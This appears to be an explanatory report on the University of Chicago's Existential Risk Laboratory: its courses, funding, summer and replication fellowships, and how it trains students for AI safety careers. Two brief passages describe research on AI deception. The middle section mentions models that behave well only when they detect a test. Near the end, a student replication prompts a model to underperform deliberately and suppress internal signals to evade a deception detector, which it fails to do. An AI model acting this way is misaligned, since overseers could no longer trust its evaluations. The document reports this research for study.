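# Zachary Rudolph on training students for careers in AI safety and existential risk

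## Who is Zachary Rudolph, and what is XLab?

The Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago studies threats that could end humanity or wreck its future, including nuclear war and advanced AI. The astrophysicist Daniel Holz founded and directs the lab. Much of its work is for students. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) lists an undergraduate class called "Are We Doomed?", a ten-week summer research fellowship, and year-round support for student research, along with conferences.

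Zachary Rudolph's role in this work is unclear. Holz teaches that class with the sociologist James Evans, and their syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024), is the only document that appears to name Rudolph. It lists three teaching assistants for winter 2024: Isabella Duan, Oksana Vickers and "Zack Rudolph". Zack is a common short form of Zachary, and the class is part of XLab's programme, so the teaching assistant is probably the Zachary Rudolph of XLab. No document found confirms this or gives Rudolph's job title or dates of employment at XLab.

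The syllabus doesn't give Rudolph's academic background either. It lists no degree or department beside the assistants' names, and the class has course numbers in both astronomy and sociology, so Rudolph could have come from either field or from another. XLab does value this kind of experience. The University of Chicago's *XLab Nuclear Program Lead*, a job advertisement online in June 2026, includes work as a teaching assistant among the preferred qualifications. Moving from the classroom to the lab's staff would be natural, but that is a guess about how such careers go and is little evidence about Rudolph's.

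No interview, talk, signed article or quoted remark by Rudolph has turned up under either form of the name. Other people have spoken publicly about the lab's student work. Physics Today quoted Holz and Jo Jiao, an undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy who helped start an XLab group on AI safety. Zephaniah Roe posted the call for the 2026 fellowship, *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* (2026), on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers read. Roe endorsed the fellowship but disclaimed any direct part in running it. These are good sources on XLab, but they don't show what Rudolph thinks.

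### Existential risk, AI safety and AI governance

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A catastrophic risk is a threat of global harm, whether or not humanity would survive and recover. Nuclear war is the standard example of an existential risk, though it is hard to say whether it would be existential or only catastrophic.

In *Are we doomed?*, a University of Chicago Magazine feature from 2023, judging by its references to current events, the astrophysicist Robert Rosner explained how nuclear war could make agriculture fail all over the world. Bombs set cities on fire, and the fires throw soot into the atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight. The palaeontologist David Jablonski, interviewed for the same feature, doubted that even a third world war would kill everyone. People live from the Antarctic coast to the high Himalayas, and judging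 from the fossil record, a wide geographic range is one of a species' best protections against upheaval. Jablonski worried about "not the extinction of the species but the misery". If he is right, nuclear war is a catastrophic risk, but it is an existential one only if the survivors couldn't rebuild, which can't be determined from fossils.

The "ruined prospects" half of the definition is also the more disputed half. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the dominant school in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, and not by extinction. In their account, that measure depends on a particular set of ethical assumptions:

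- utilitarian: what matters is the total amount of wellbeing;
- transhumanist: technology should carry people past their present biological limits;
- longtermist: the interests of far-future generations should weigh heavily in decisions now.

Cremer and Kemp object that most people do not hold these values, yet those in the field often speak about humanity as a whole. They also call the approach undemocratic because it suits elites who are helping to create the risks.

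This may not apply to much of XLab's work. In its biography of Holz, the University of Chicago gives nuclear war, climate change and AI-fuelled disinformation as examples of the threats the lab studies. The last two don't clearly fit the strict definition. Elisabeth Moyer, an atmospheric scientist at Chicago, told the University of Chicago Magazine that two degrees of warming will not kill the species, though it will flood coastlines and make some places unfit to live in. Holz described disinformation as a "threat multiplier" because people who cannot agree on basic facts will struggle to deal with any other danger. So a fair part of what XLab studies is catastrophic rather than existential risk, despite the lab's name.

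AI safety is research and practice aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by acting against human intentions. Jiao distinguishes between the concern that malicious people will use AI to do harm and the concern that superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, might work against the humans who built it.

One past topic in the summer fellowship, "situational awareness and deception in AI agents", belongs to the second part. Situational awareness here means a model's information about its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every check and still be dangerous in use. A researcher can look for this by giving the model the same task twice, once with signs of a test and once without, and comparing the results.

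AI governance means the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI, and the study of them. One of the readings that Holz and Evans assigned is a governance proposal. Joseph Bak-Coleman, Carl Bergstrom and their co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2023 for an international panel on digital technology, including ChatGPT, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The panel would bring the evidence together without needing to train or repair any models.

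### How XLab began

XLab grew out of a course that two professors designed and a fellowship with close ties to a student group. The course and the fellowship started about a year apart and had rather different priorities.

The course came first, in the spring of 2021, when Holz and Evans taught "Are We Doomed?" online as part of Big Problems, a Chicago programme of undergraduate courses on matters of global concern. They had planned it before COVID-19 appeared and had to rush to add material on the pandemic. More than 75 undergraduates enrolled. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, the course focused on nuclear war, climate change and, increasingly, disinformation, with AI and pandemics "waiting in the wings" until COVID-19 made pandemics more prominent.

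That order of priorities matches Holz's work outside the university. He chairs the expert board that helps the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents global catastrophe. The magazine called the course "a sort of proving ground" for a laboratory Holz was still planning.

The fellowship began in the summer of 2022 as the Chicago School of Existential Risk. Its web page was on the site of the university's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out, from evidence, how to do the most good. According to its own description, the fellowship offered undergraduates and graduate students twelve weeks of full-time, in-person research on dangers from advances in AI and biosecurity. The description does not mention nuclear war or climate change, the main subjects of the course.

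According to *Salad Days*, a LessWrong post, the University of Chicago's AI safety student group also grew out of the effective altruism group, starting at a dinner the effective altruists held in 2022.

By May 2023 the fellowship had taken the name Existential Risk Laboratory. The magazine feature from the same year still describes XLab as "in the planning stages", so the fellowship seems to have taken the name before most of the lab existed. It is probably best to date the student programme to 2022 and the larger lab to 2023 or a little after. Physics Today puts the founding "a few years" after 2012, which is most of a decade too early, although Holz dates the summer programme to 2022 in the same article.

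XLab is an initiative rather than a department. It is now part of the university's Physical Sciences Division, presumably because Holz is a professor of physics and astronomy. The University of Chicago advertisement for the nuclear post describes XLab's team as small and grant-funded, and offers the job for "as long as funding allows". The person hired would run events such as the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, whose declaration 129 laureates signed. They would also find students interested in nuclear risk, connect them with mentors and help with the summer fellowship. Student training at XLab is evidently part of several people's jobs, which makes it even harder to work out Rudolph's duties from how XLab is organised.

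### Who pays for it

Outside donors have paid for the student work from the start. The largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that advises wealthy donors on where to give. It backed the fellowship four years in a row. Open Philanthropy's *University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program 2024* (2024) describes the third grant, and Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) describes the fourth. Good Ventures is a foundation that pays out many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

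The other known funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit started by the physicist Max Tegmark and concerned with existential risks. It announced its grant on 6 July 2023 under the title *The University of Chicago* (2023).

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $207,000 over 18 months | The fellowship, as the Chicago School of Existential Risk |
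| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000 | The summer fellowship, under the XLab name |
| July 2023 (announced) | Future of Life Institute | $380,000 | A postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and the summer fellowship |
| June 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $301,800 | The summer fellowship |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy, via Good Ventures | $380,800 in two grants | The summer fellowship |

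These grants total about $1.55 million, roughly three quarters of it from Open Philanthropy. The 2025 money was split between the university and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups in this field. Good Ventures lists the university's share as $244,728, a figure it updated in August 2025. If the total did not change then, the Initiative received about $136,000.

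The two funders seem to have had different aims. Open Philanthropy, the larger one, described XLab in 2023 as "a summer research fellowship" and filed the grant under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. By 2024 it was using the heading "capacity building". Its 2025 grant came from a request for work that builds capacity to deal with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of an industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy has therefore been funding people more than findings, and its interest has shifted towards AI.

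The Future of Life Institute funded something closer to an academic programme, with the goal of eventually offering a minor in Existential Risk Studies. The minor was to come through "an entity with active faculty research groups", which suggests that XLab did not yet have such groups in 2023. Three years later, Holz still described a degree programme as a plan.

The latest of these grants dates from May 2025. XLab has since advertised a 2026 summer fellowship with stipends and, later, the grant-funded nuclear post. The 2025 money may have covered more than its label suggests, but it seems more likely that there are newer grants.

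## Why train students at a university, and how broadly?

Rudolph's public record consists of comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, under the username ZacharyRudolph. One opens with "Hey, Zack from XLab here". In another, Rudolph mentions having run Chicago's existential risk fellowship "this summer". That almost certainly means 2022, the fellowship's first year, since the comments that follow are about events that November. So Rudolph was running the fellowship, XLab's main student programme, well before the 2024 class.

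None of the comments is about how XLab should teach. The closest is a defence of effective altruism student groups from 18 November 2022, a week after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors. Earlier that day, Davidmanheim (2022) had suggested in *EA is a global community* that effective altruism stop trying to be one worldwide community. Campus recruitment and central funding for it would end, but students could still run reading groups if the aim was to get people to consider ideas rather than join a movement.

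Rudolph disagreed "pretty strongly", partly because a single campus may have too few students who care enough about any one problem to keep a club going. Suppose eight would turn up for AI, six for pandemics and five for nuclear war. Three separate clubs would each need organisers and would probably fold, while one club for all three would have nineteen members. If the broad groups disappeared, Rudolph expected students' attention to go mostly to consulting, finance and tech firms.

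Rudolph also thought that a community with no fixed cause makes it easier for people to change their priorities when new evidence appears, as the movement had done several times. Someone who comes to think pandemics are more urgent than AI can stay in a general club and change projects, but would have to leave an AI club.

The same thread contains a case that fits. The commenter aogara had spent three years in an unrelated job, reading more and more about start-ups and finance. When aogara went back to university, the leader of the effective altruism group there suggested joining a reading group. A few months later, aogara quit a part-time job at a start-up and began working on AI safety. This is only one person's story, and students who found the groups dull are unlikely to post on the forum.

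In reply to another commenter, Davidmanheim argued that educating machine-learning researchers about the risks is better than drawing them into a community with goals they needn't share. That seems right for people who already have a profession, but Rudolph was mainly defending college groups, and the argument is less convincing for undergraduates, many of whom haven't chosen a profession yet.

All of this is about breadth across causes. Rudolph does not appear to have published anything comparing multidisciplinary with technical training, or explaining what universities in particular should teach. Rudolph's own education included some of both. In older comments in *All of ZacharyRudolph's Comments + Replies*, Rudolph mentions a year of undergraduate research on population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people) and a return to calculus after a long break from mathematics.

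### Why a beginner's research might be useful

In his comments, Rudolph gives reasons to interest students in these problems, but no reason to think their research would be any good. XLab addressed that question in its call for the 2026 summer fellowship.

The argument starts with how young the field is. Researchers in AI safety and security have not agreed on what the foundational problems are, and the technology is changing quickly, so they have probably overlooked important questions and approaches. XLab describes the literature as shallow enough for a dedicated junior researcher to reach the frontier in months, so newcomers can find some of those questions.

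XLab applies the same reasoning to the overlap between AI and nuclear security, where "vanishingly few" people know both subjects. It adds that nuclear specialists have neglected what happens after a bomb goes off, including nuclear winter and civil defence, and still rely on Cold War assumptions about deterrence. The fellowship is meant to give people time to find neglected questions in all these areas, so each fellow chooses and justifies a question instead of assisting on someone else's project.

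XLab gives no figures for any of this, though the lack of agreement in AI safety is easy to believe. That disagreement also makes the claim about the frontier harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious where the frontier is if nobody agrees on the foundations. A student could read the main papers on deception in AI models in a few weeks and still have little idea whether deception is the right thing to study.

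There is some evidence for XLab's view that beginners can do useful work. Holz told the podcast host Liron Shapira (2026) about a student project that tries to reproduce published results in AI and AI safety. The students had already failed to replicate some of them, which also means that some of what beginners read while catching up to current research may be wrong.

AI systems also seem to be doing a growing share of AI research, which makes "months" a less reliable estimate. A student with good AI tools can read papers and write code faster than before, but so can everyone else, and the models under study may be out of date by the end of the summer. AI is also increasingly able to carry out clearly specified experiments. Deciding which experiment is worth running is harder to specify, so XLab's argument is probably stronger for finding questions than for answering them. That is a reason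 to let fellows choose their own questions.

### Holz's case for breadth

Holz put all this in a university because students kept telling him they wanted to learn about these threats and make a difference, and he had nothing to offer them. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is based on the Chicago campus, but it is not a research unit. Holz told Shapira there was no major in existential risk, no journal and no real research community.

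The last part is too strong. The University of Cambridge has had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012, and according to Physics Today it started a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025. The first class has about 30 students, from fields including mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics. But an undergraduate in Chicago couldn't easily make use of that.

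The case for breadth is that the threats interact. When people worry about AI, Holz told Physics Today, "it's generally AI plus something else", such as nuclear command and control, infrastructure, cyberattacks or disinformation. Suppose an AI system in a nuclear command chain misreads a signal and missiles are in the air within minutes. A machine-learning specialist might be able to explain the misreading but not know who had the authority to launch or how long they had to decide. A nuclear specialist might know the launch procedure but be unable to explain why the system misread the signal.

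Holz has been trying to put the interactions into a "doomsday equation". He told Shapira that each risk looks reasonable by itself, but that even mild links between them change the total radically. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious nuclear crisis in a given decade, and a 10% chance that such a crisis ends in a launch. The chance of nuclear war by this route is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If disinformation doubles the chance of a crisis, the total becomes 2%. If AI in the warning systems also doubles the chance that a crisis ends in a launch, the total becomes 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Someone who studied only disinformation or only AI would have estimated 2%.

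One of XLab's student projects works across subjects in this way. The students use AI tools to map AI data centres. The map shows how the industry is growing, but Holz pointed out that it could also be a target list for a country trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If companies put small nuclear reactors beside the data centres, the reactors become targets too.

Different threats can also have the same consequences. S. M. Amadae, who directs the Cambridge centre, told Physics Today that volcanic eruptions, climate change and nuclear winter can all lead to food shortages. A student who works on emergency food supplies doesn't need to know which of the three will happen.

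Holz eventually wants to create "a new discipline that holistically addresses existential threats". XLab would start with a minor or a major, and he would like every campus in the world to teach the subject. He says that XLab's students don't want to pick one threat and ignore the rest. This is good evidence of demand for broad training, but it doesn't show that such training produces better researchers. A discipline also needs methods that its members can teach and criticise. The doomsday equation might become such a method, but Holz has only begun to work it out.

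### What "Are We Doomed?" covered

The course is the best example of what Holz means by breadth. Holz and Evans planned these nine sessions for winter 2024, when Rudolph was a teaching assistant.

| Date | Subject | Guest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 January | Introduction, the Doomsday Clock and nuclear war | Rachel Bronson, then head of the *Bulletin* |
| 11 January | Superintelligence and the alignment problem | Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher |
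| 18 January | Uncertainty and apocalypse | David Wallace-Wells, climate journalist |
| 25 January | Climate change | David Archer, climate scientist |
| 1 February | Misinformation and conflict | Carl Bergstrom, biologist |
| 8 February | Utopia and dystopia | Jacqueline Feke, philosopher |
| 15 February | Policy and government action | Jerry Brown, former governor of California |
| 22 February | Pandemics and other biological threats | Asha George, of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense |
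| 29 February | The future of existential threats | Martin Rees, astrophysicist |

Each session lasted nearly three hours. The second week covered the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Students read a paper on managing AI risks by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, an overview of possible AI catastrophes, and an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why superintelligence is worth worrying about. The most technical item was an optional one-hour video on how large language models work. For the pandemic week, students watched the film *Contagion*, and for utopia and dystopia they read E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" and parts of Plato's *Republic*.

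The final project wasn't technical either, at least when the course first ran in 2021. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, students had to make "one modest object that belongs to this future world".

A student who did all the reading would know roughly what a nuclear strategist, a climate scientist and an AI researcher each worry about. That would help them choose a field and talk to people in the others, but it wouldn't prepare them to run an experiment on a language model. The schedule is also less integrated than Holz's argument would suggest, since most of the threats have a week to themselves. The AI session lists only superintelligence and alignment as topics, with no other threat alongside them. The guests and the discussion may have made connections that the syllabus doesn't show.

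### How the fellowship narrowed

The summer fellowship used to be nearly as broad as the course. XLab's call for applications, *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* (2023), covered AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, extreme climate change and nuclear safety, as well as policy in each area. At least half the projects were to be on AI. Students from any field could apply, and they didn't need research experience, previous contact with existential risk or a finished proposal. Rudolph posted the call and was the contact for questions, but it is written on behalf of XLab, as "we", and isn't evidence of Rudolph's own opinions.

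In 2024 the list became AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and "risk multipliers", which included climate-induced migration, weak infrastructure and wars between states. Climate change, once a subject of its own, was now treated as something that makes other dangers worse. XLab's suggested topics that year included controlling access to computing power and growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war.

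The 2025 call kept the same scope, welcoming all majors and experience levels. JoNeedsSleep (2025) posted it as *Call for Applications*, with Rudolph as one of two contacts. The University of Chicago advertised it to graduate students in almost the same words.

A historian or a biologist could get in, but an interesting project was not enough. In an undated reply to a rejected applicant, ZacharyRudolph listed common reasons for turning people down before an interview, including answers that seemed to come from ChatGPT, answers that didn't make clear how the work would reduce global catastrophic risk, and answers that left it unclear how far the applicant shared XLab's mission.

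The 2026 fellowship is for people working on AI safety and security, nuclear security, or the overlap between the two. It no longer covers pathogens or climate, though it still includes nuclear winter as part of nuclear security, and XLab has not explained the change. One past fellowship project looked for ways to monitor pandemics through wastewater, and it is hard to see where a similar project would fit now.

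XLab also became more selective about experience in 2026. Its ideal applicant now has shown commitment to a career in AI safety or nuclear security, is already familiar with the field and can work independently. In 2023, students could use the fellowship to find out whether the field interested them.

XLab's fellowship still requires no technical background, so a student of history or law can propose a project on governance or nuclear policy. Fellows with technical projects should already have completed ARENA, a course in the machine-learning skills that AI safety researchers use, or something similar. The lab now covers fewer threats but continues to take students from many disciplines, and it leaves most of the technical teaching to others.

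### Should AI come first?

Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates*, thinks it is a mistake to treat the threats as equal. In early 2026 he told Holz that AI was "in a league of its own". He put the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI by 2050 at about 50%, the chance of nuclear war killing at least half of humanity by then at about 20%, and the chance of climate change doing so at about 1%.

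Shapira's argument rests on more than those numbers. He said the world has a good chance of getting through any given year with nuclear weapons, and can keep muddling through. With pandemics, better medicine may keep ahead of worse pathogens. But superintelligence, he argued, might be only a few years away, nobody knows how to control it, and a failure would be irreversible. Companies normally learn by making mistakes and correcting them, but they might not get the chance to correct their first serious mistake with superintelligence.

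If Shapira is right, a university that sends a bright student into climate policy is wasting someone it badly needs elsewhere.

Holz agreed with much of this. His estimate for uncontrolled AI was 10 to 20%, with a lot of uncertainty, and he was open to a much higher figure. He objected mainly to the idea of muddling through. He thought the world was lucky to survive the Cold War, and that 50% would be an optimistic estimate of its chances of doing so. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had just expired. A new arms race would also include China, and three countries can't each have more weapons than the other two combined.

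Holz also rejected the contrast with climate change. Shapira expected better technology to deal with warming over the next fifty years, and Holz asked why the same optimism shouldn't apply to AI. Shapira answered that with AI there would be no time to try again. Holz thought the same was true of the climate, which responds so slowly that a remedy begun after conditions became unbearable would come decades too late.

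Holz is persuasive on nuclear war, but less so when he says that all the threats are "equally a concern", since he had accepted earlier in the conversation that climate change by itself is not on the level of a full nuclear war. He can defend the weaker claim that climate change makes the other dangers more likely. That is a reason for students to know about climate change, but not necessarily for many of them to specialise in it.

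Someone can accept Shapira's ranking without wanting every student to do technical research. The value of one more person depends on how many people already work on a problem as well as on how big it is, which is why XLab emphasizes the shortage of people who know both AI and nuclear security. Shapira's preferred policy is an internationally coordinated pause in AI development. To negotiate and verify one, governments would need not only people who understand AI but also people who know how arms control treaties have worked and failed.

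## How does XLab prepare students for careers, and does it work?

Rudolph has not publicly compared careers in AI companies, government and research, or said what a student needs for each. A few of the forum comments touch on careers, and the most useful is a short account of the first fellowship, in 2022.

XLab advertised that year only to Chicago students, and about two thirds of the fellows were new to effective altruism and existential risk. Rudolph reported "a dramatic increase" in how important these newcomers thought the work was, and they also felt more familiar with it. Many wrote that they intended to work on existential risk, which they had not said when asked the same question earlier. Rudolph gave no figures for these changes, and what fellows intend at the end of a good summer is much weaker evidence that the program works than the jobs they later take.

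An organiser of the equivalent programme at Cambridge replied that a joint survey of several such fellowships had produced different results. Cambridge had more than 650 applicants for about 24 places, so it may have picked people who already cared about the subject and had less room to change. Fellows in the joint survey said they had learned to do research, but on average felt no more comfortable taking on a research project than before.

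Judging by other comments, Rudolph thinks contact with senior people helps a career. They will often give a stranger substantial advice on a project because they both belong to the same community, and Rudolph called the value of this "enormous". Rudolph also seems to think it helps to choose questions that matter. As an undergraduate wondering whether to pursue philosophy, Rudolph looked for questions whose answers would make "a substantive difference" to what people do. XLab later applied a similar test when it turned down applicants who couldn't explain how their work would reduce risk.

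Rudolph suggested paying private organisations to assess how policies would affect future generations, so that a public institute could later adopt a tested method. This would create jobs close to government, but Rudolph was arguing for the institutions and did not present them as a career route.

### Ten weeks in Chicago

Applications for the 2026 Summer Research Fellowship closed on 15 March. XLab asked applicants to spend no more than three hours on the form, and expected those who already had a proposal to need about half an hour. Applicants needed permission to work in the United States, because XLab cannot sponsor visas. This excluded most students at universities outside the country, though international students at American universities could usually apply.

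The programme ran from 15 June to 22 August and had places for 15 to 20 fellows. Each received $10,000, a room in a university dormitory, a full meal plan and money for weekday lunches. In 2025 the University of Chicago had advertised $7,500 with housing and meals, so the stipend rose by a third in a year. Fellows doing technical research also got $4,000 to rent computing power and use commercial AI models.

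Each fellow first chooses a research question, then has to justify its importance and find a suitable method. A research manager on XLab's staff meets regularly with each fellow to keep the project moving. Fellows also have to find and approach an outside mentor, with some help from staff, for advice on the subject itself. The fellowship includes workshops on forecasting, research methods and open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from public material such as satellite images and company records. Fellows can also ask researchers and people who work in policy about their careers.

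By the end of the fellowship, each fellow should have a substantial piece of writing, such as a journal article, a workshop submission or a white paper. Some may then continue as affiliate researchers. XLab expects the fellowship to be fellows' main commitment, so they can't combine it with another internship or a full course load.

### The cost of choosing your own question

XLab describes the fellowship as practice for leading a research programme. Letting fellows choose their own questions makes sense as career training, because someone who wants to lead research has to learn to decide which experiments are worth doing. A research assistant can spend a summer cleaning data and running someone else's code without making that decision. A finished first-author paper also helps fellows when they apply for jobs.

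The choice puts a beginner at a disadvantage, though. Suppose a fellow takes two weeks to settle on a question and another week to find a mentor, and needs the last two weeks for writing. That leaves five weeks for the research. If the first experiment fails in week six, the fellow has little time to try another. An assistant on an existing project would probably have working code on the first day and a supervisor who already knew which approaches had failed. The supervisor would also need the result, and so would have more reason than an outside mentor to stay involved.

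Fellows who already know people in the field probably find mentors most easily. If Rudolph is right that senior people help strangers because they share a community, students from outside that community start at a disadvantage and need the staff's introductions more.

XLab used to give beginners more help at this stage. In *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship*, it promised that staff and the mentor would help a fellow both find and refine a project. The 2024 call, which Rudolph also posted, let less experienced fellows submit a literature review as their final product, which is a much safer ten-week project than an original experiment.

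The same call quotes fellows from 2023. One had planned to write a governance report because they doubted they could do anything technical, but came away believing they could "initiate and execute a research project decently". Another said they got the basic understanding of AI they needed for their report by talking with other fellows. XLab chose these quotations for an advertisement, so they can't show how often the fellowship goes well. They suggest that fellows learn a lot from each other, which partly makes up for not having a close supervisor.

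### The student group

Students can start long before the fellowship. According to *Salad Days*, the first AI safety group at Chicago met in the stairwells of a dormitory in 2022 and wrote in chalk on the concrete walls. It had no money, food or mentors, and couldn't book rooms because it wasn't a registered student organisation.

The undergraduate AI safety group that Jo Jiao helped start at XLab is much better organised. It hosts speakers, runs groups on AI strategy and research, and has its own fellowship for students who want to learn about AI governance, security and safety research. Jiao told Physics Today that students are at the start of the talent pipeline, and that the group tries to "help them orient their careers". It is unclear whether this group grew out of the one in the stairwells.

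*Salad Days* argues that when student groups become comfortable, it gets harder to tell why students join. At a 2022 retreat for Midwestern students, the organisers cooked pasta and washed the dishes themselves, although they had a grant that would have paid for food. People who mainly wanted money or status would have found this off-putting and stayed away. Some student groups now have more than $10,000 a year, and internships at AI safety organisations can pay $100 an hour, so joining is weaker evidence of a student's motives.

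Commenting on a scheme to pay the leaders of student groups, Rudolph pointed out that an 18- or 19-year-old who had just taken over a group might think it presumptuous, or even wrong, to ask for money for altruistic work, especially if they needed the money to put in more hours. Washing dishes may filter out careerists, but unpaid work also filters out students who have to earn their rent. I expect the second effect to be larger for a ten-week, full-time programme, so XLab was probably right to pay.

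### Repeating other people's experiments

In 2026 XLab also ran the Second Look fellowship, in which students repeat published AI safety experiments. Its founder argued in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* that researchers have an incentive to present their successes and bury the limitations, and that outsiders rarely study a paper closely enough to find those limitations. Students therefore rebuild each experiment from its written description and check whether they get the same result. The founder expected most papers to hold up, with at most a couple of very minor problems.

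One team repeated a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, who had found that a language model can partly control its internal activity. When researchers tell the model to think about a concept while it writes an unrelated sentence, the concept shows up more strongly in that activity than when they tell it not to. This could be a sign of metacognition, meaning that the model monitors and directs its own processing.

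The students tested Qwen3 models of several sizes. At each layer, they measured how closely the model's activity matched the pattern that represents a concept, under both instructions. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* (2026) reports that the effect appeared even in models with a billion parameters or fewer and did not grow with model size. The students therefore suspected that the model merely tags the concept named in the prompt as relevant, which would be simpler than metacognition.

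They also tested whether a model could use this control to evade a deception detector. They had it underperform on purpose and told it to suppress the internal signal the detector uses, but it couldn't evade detection. The original finding held up, but it looks less like self-awareness, and for now less dangerous, than a reader might have feared.

Another team rebuilt experiments by Stevinson and colleagues from scratch. The experiments studied small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it. In one test, the paper reported that the model still classified 87% of inputs correctly under attack. The code released with the paper gave 97%, and the students' version gave 71%. The released code left out the random starting points and repeated attempts described in the paper, which make the attack stronger. The paper's main claims held up, but anyone who had only rerun the code would have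 thought the model more resistant to attack than it was.

Second Look may be better training for a beginner than the summer fellowship, because the question is already chosen and the student can check their work against a published result. Tracking down the cause of a mismatch teaches careful experimental work, though the student learns much less about choosing a question. A student could sensibly do Second Look first and the research fellowship a year later, but XLab doesn't require that order.

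Second Look also plans to pay one part-time undergraduate to rerun selected experiments whenever a company releases a new model. Each rerun should cost less than $5,000. AI tools already do much of the coding, so the student would mostly check the results and explain them clearly.

### Where the fellows went

Holz told Physics Today in June 2026 that more than 100 students had taken part in the summer fellowship since 2022. That averages more than 20 a year over five summers, but XLab planned for 10 to 20 fellows in 2023 and 15 to 20 in 2026. Either the other summers had more fellows or Holz was counting some people outside the main groups.

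XLab does not appear to have published a list of where its students went next, but some information about a few of them is available online. According to the profile *Coleman Snell*, Snell works on AI governance, held a research position at XLab, has been a visiting researcher at Cambridge's existential risk centre and helped found an AI safety laboratory at Cornell. A 2025 fellow spoke that year at an international conference on the security risks of systems with many AI agents, and organised workshops on technical AI safety in 2026. These are good outcomes, but they may not be typical, because people with good outcomes are the easiest to find online.

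Even a complete list would not show how much the training added, because XLab now prefers applicants already committed to the field. If 16 of 20 fellows later got jobs in the field, but 14 of them would have done so anyway, the fellowship would have produced only two extra careers. XLab could get a better estimate by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they should be about as committed and able as those who narrowly got in.

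The 2022 fellows were a better group for detecting an effect, because most of them were new to the subject. Organisers of a similar Swiss programme thought less committed applicants were a riskier choice but might benefit more, since committed applicants were more likely to get into another programme. XLab has moved towards more committed applicants, which will probably raise the share of fellows who end up in the field and lower the share who are there because of XLab.

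MATS, a larger AI safety fellowship based in Berkeley and London, does publish outcomes. In its call for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows so far and said that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. A second announcement limits the 80% to people who finished before 2025, which is reasonable because more recent fellows may still be studying.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and their opinions about what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

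*9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports an earlier outcome for the Pivotal fellowship, with about 70% of recent fellows continuing on funded extensions of up to six months.

| | XLab | MATS | Pivotal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Stipend | $10,000 | $15,000 | £6,000 to £8,000 |
| Computing budget | $4,000, technical fellows only | $12,000 | £2,500 or more |
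| Mentor | Fellow finds one, with help | Programme provides one | Programme provides one |
| Reported outcome | None found | About 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security | About 70% of recent fellows got extensions |

XLab shouldn't expect to match MATS, because it offers less money and computing power, also covers nuclear security, and does not place fellows with researchers at the leading AI companies. Those connections matter for hiring. Anthropic runs its own fellowship and says that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. That fellowship also serves as a long job interview, which XLab cannot offer.

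### Are donors steering students?

In 2023 the Washington Post reported on a broader criticism of the field, that wealthy donors were steering students at elite universities towards speculative AI risks. Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders and XLab's largest known donor, replied that these risks had received too little attention partly because people thought them speculative.

The critics are right that pay can affect whether a student spends the summer studying runaway AI or, say, biased hiring software, if only the first is paid. Surveys like the one from 2022 can't show whether newcomers leave a fellowship far more worried because they learned something true or because they spent ten weeks among people who were already worried. But donors fund most kinds of research that companies and governments neglect, and paying for a student's training doesn't make the risk less real.

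Since 2023, it has become possible for students to test some of these worries directly, as the Second Look team did with its deception detector, and such tests can produce evidence against them. The summer fellowship has also become less of a recruiting tool, because it now prefers people who have already chosen the field. The student group does more of the persuading, so the criticism now applies best to that group.

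The training can also be useful for jobs at AI companies, which test their own models for dangerous behaviour, and at outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Second Look should be good preparation for this testing, since evaluators also have to run experiments carefully and say when the results don't match what a company or paper has reported.
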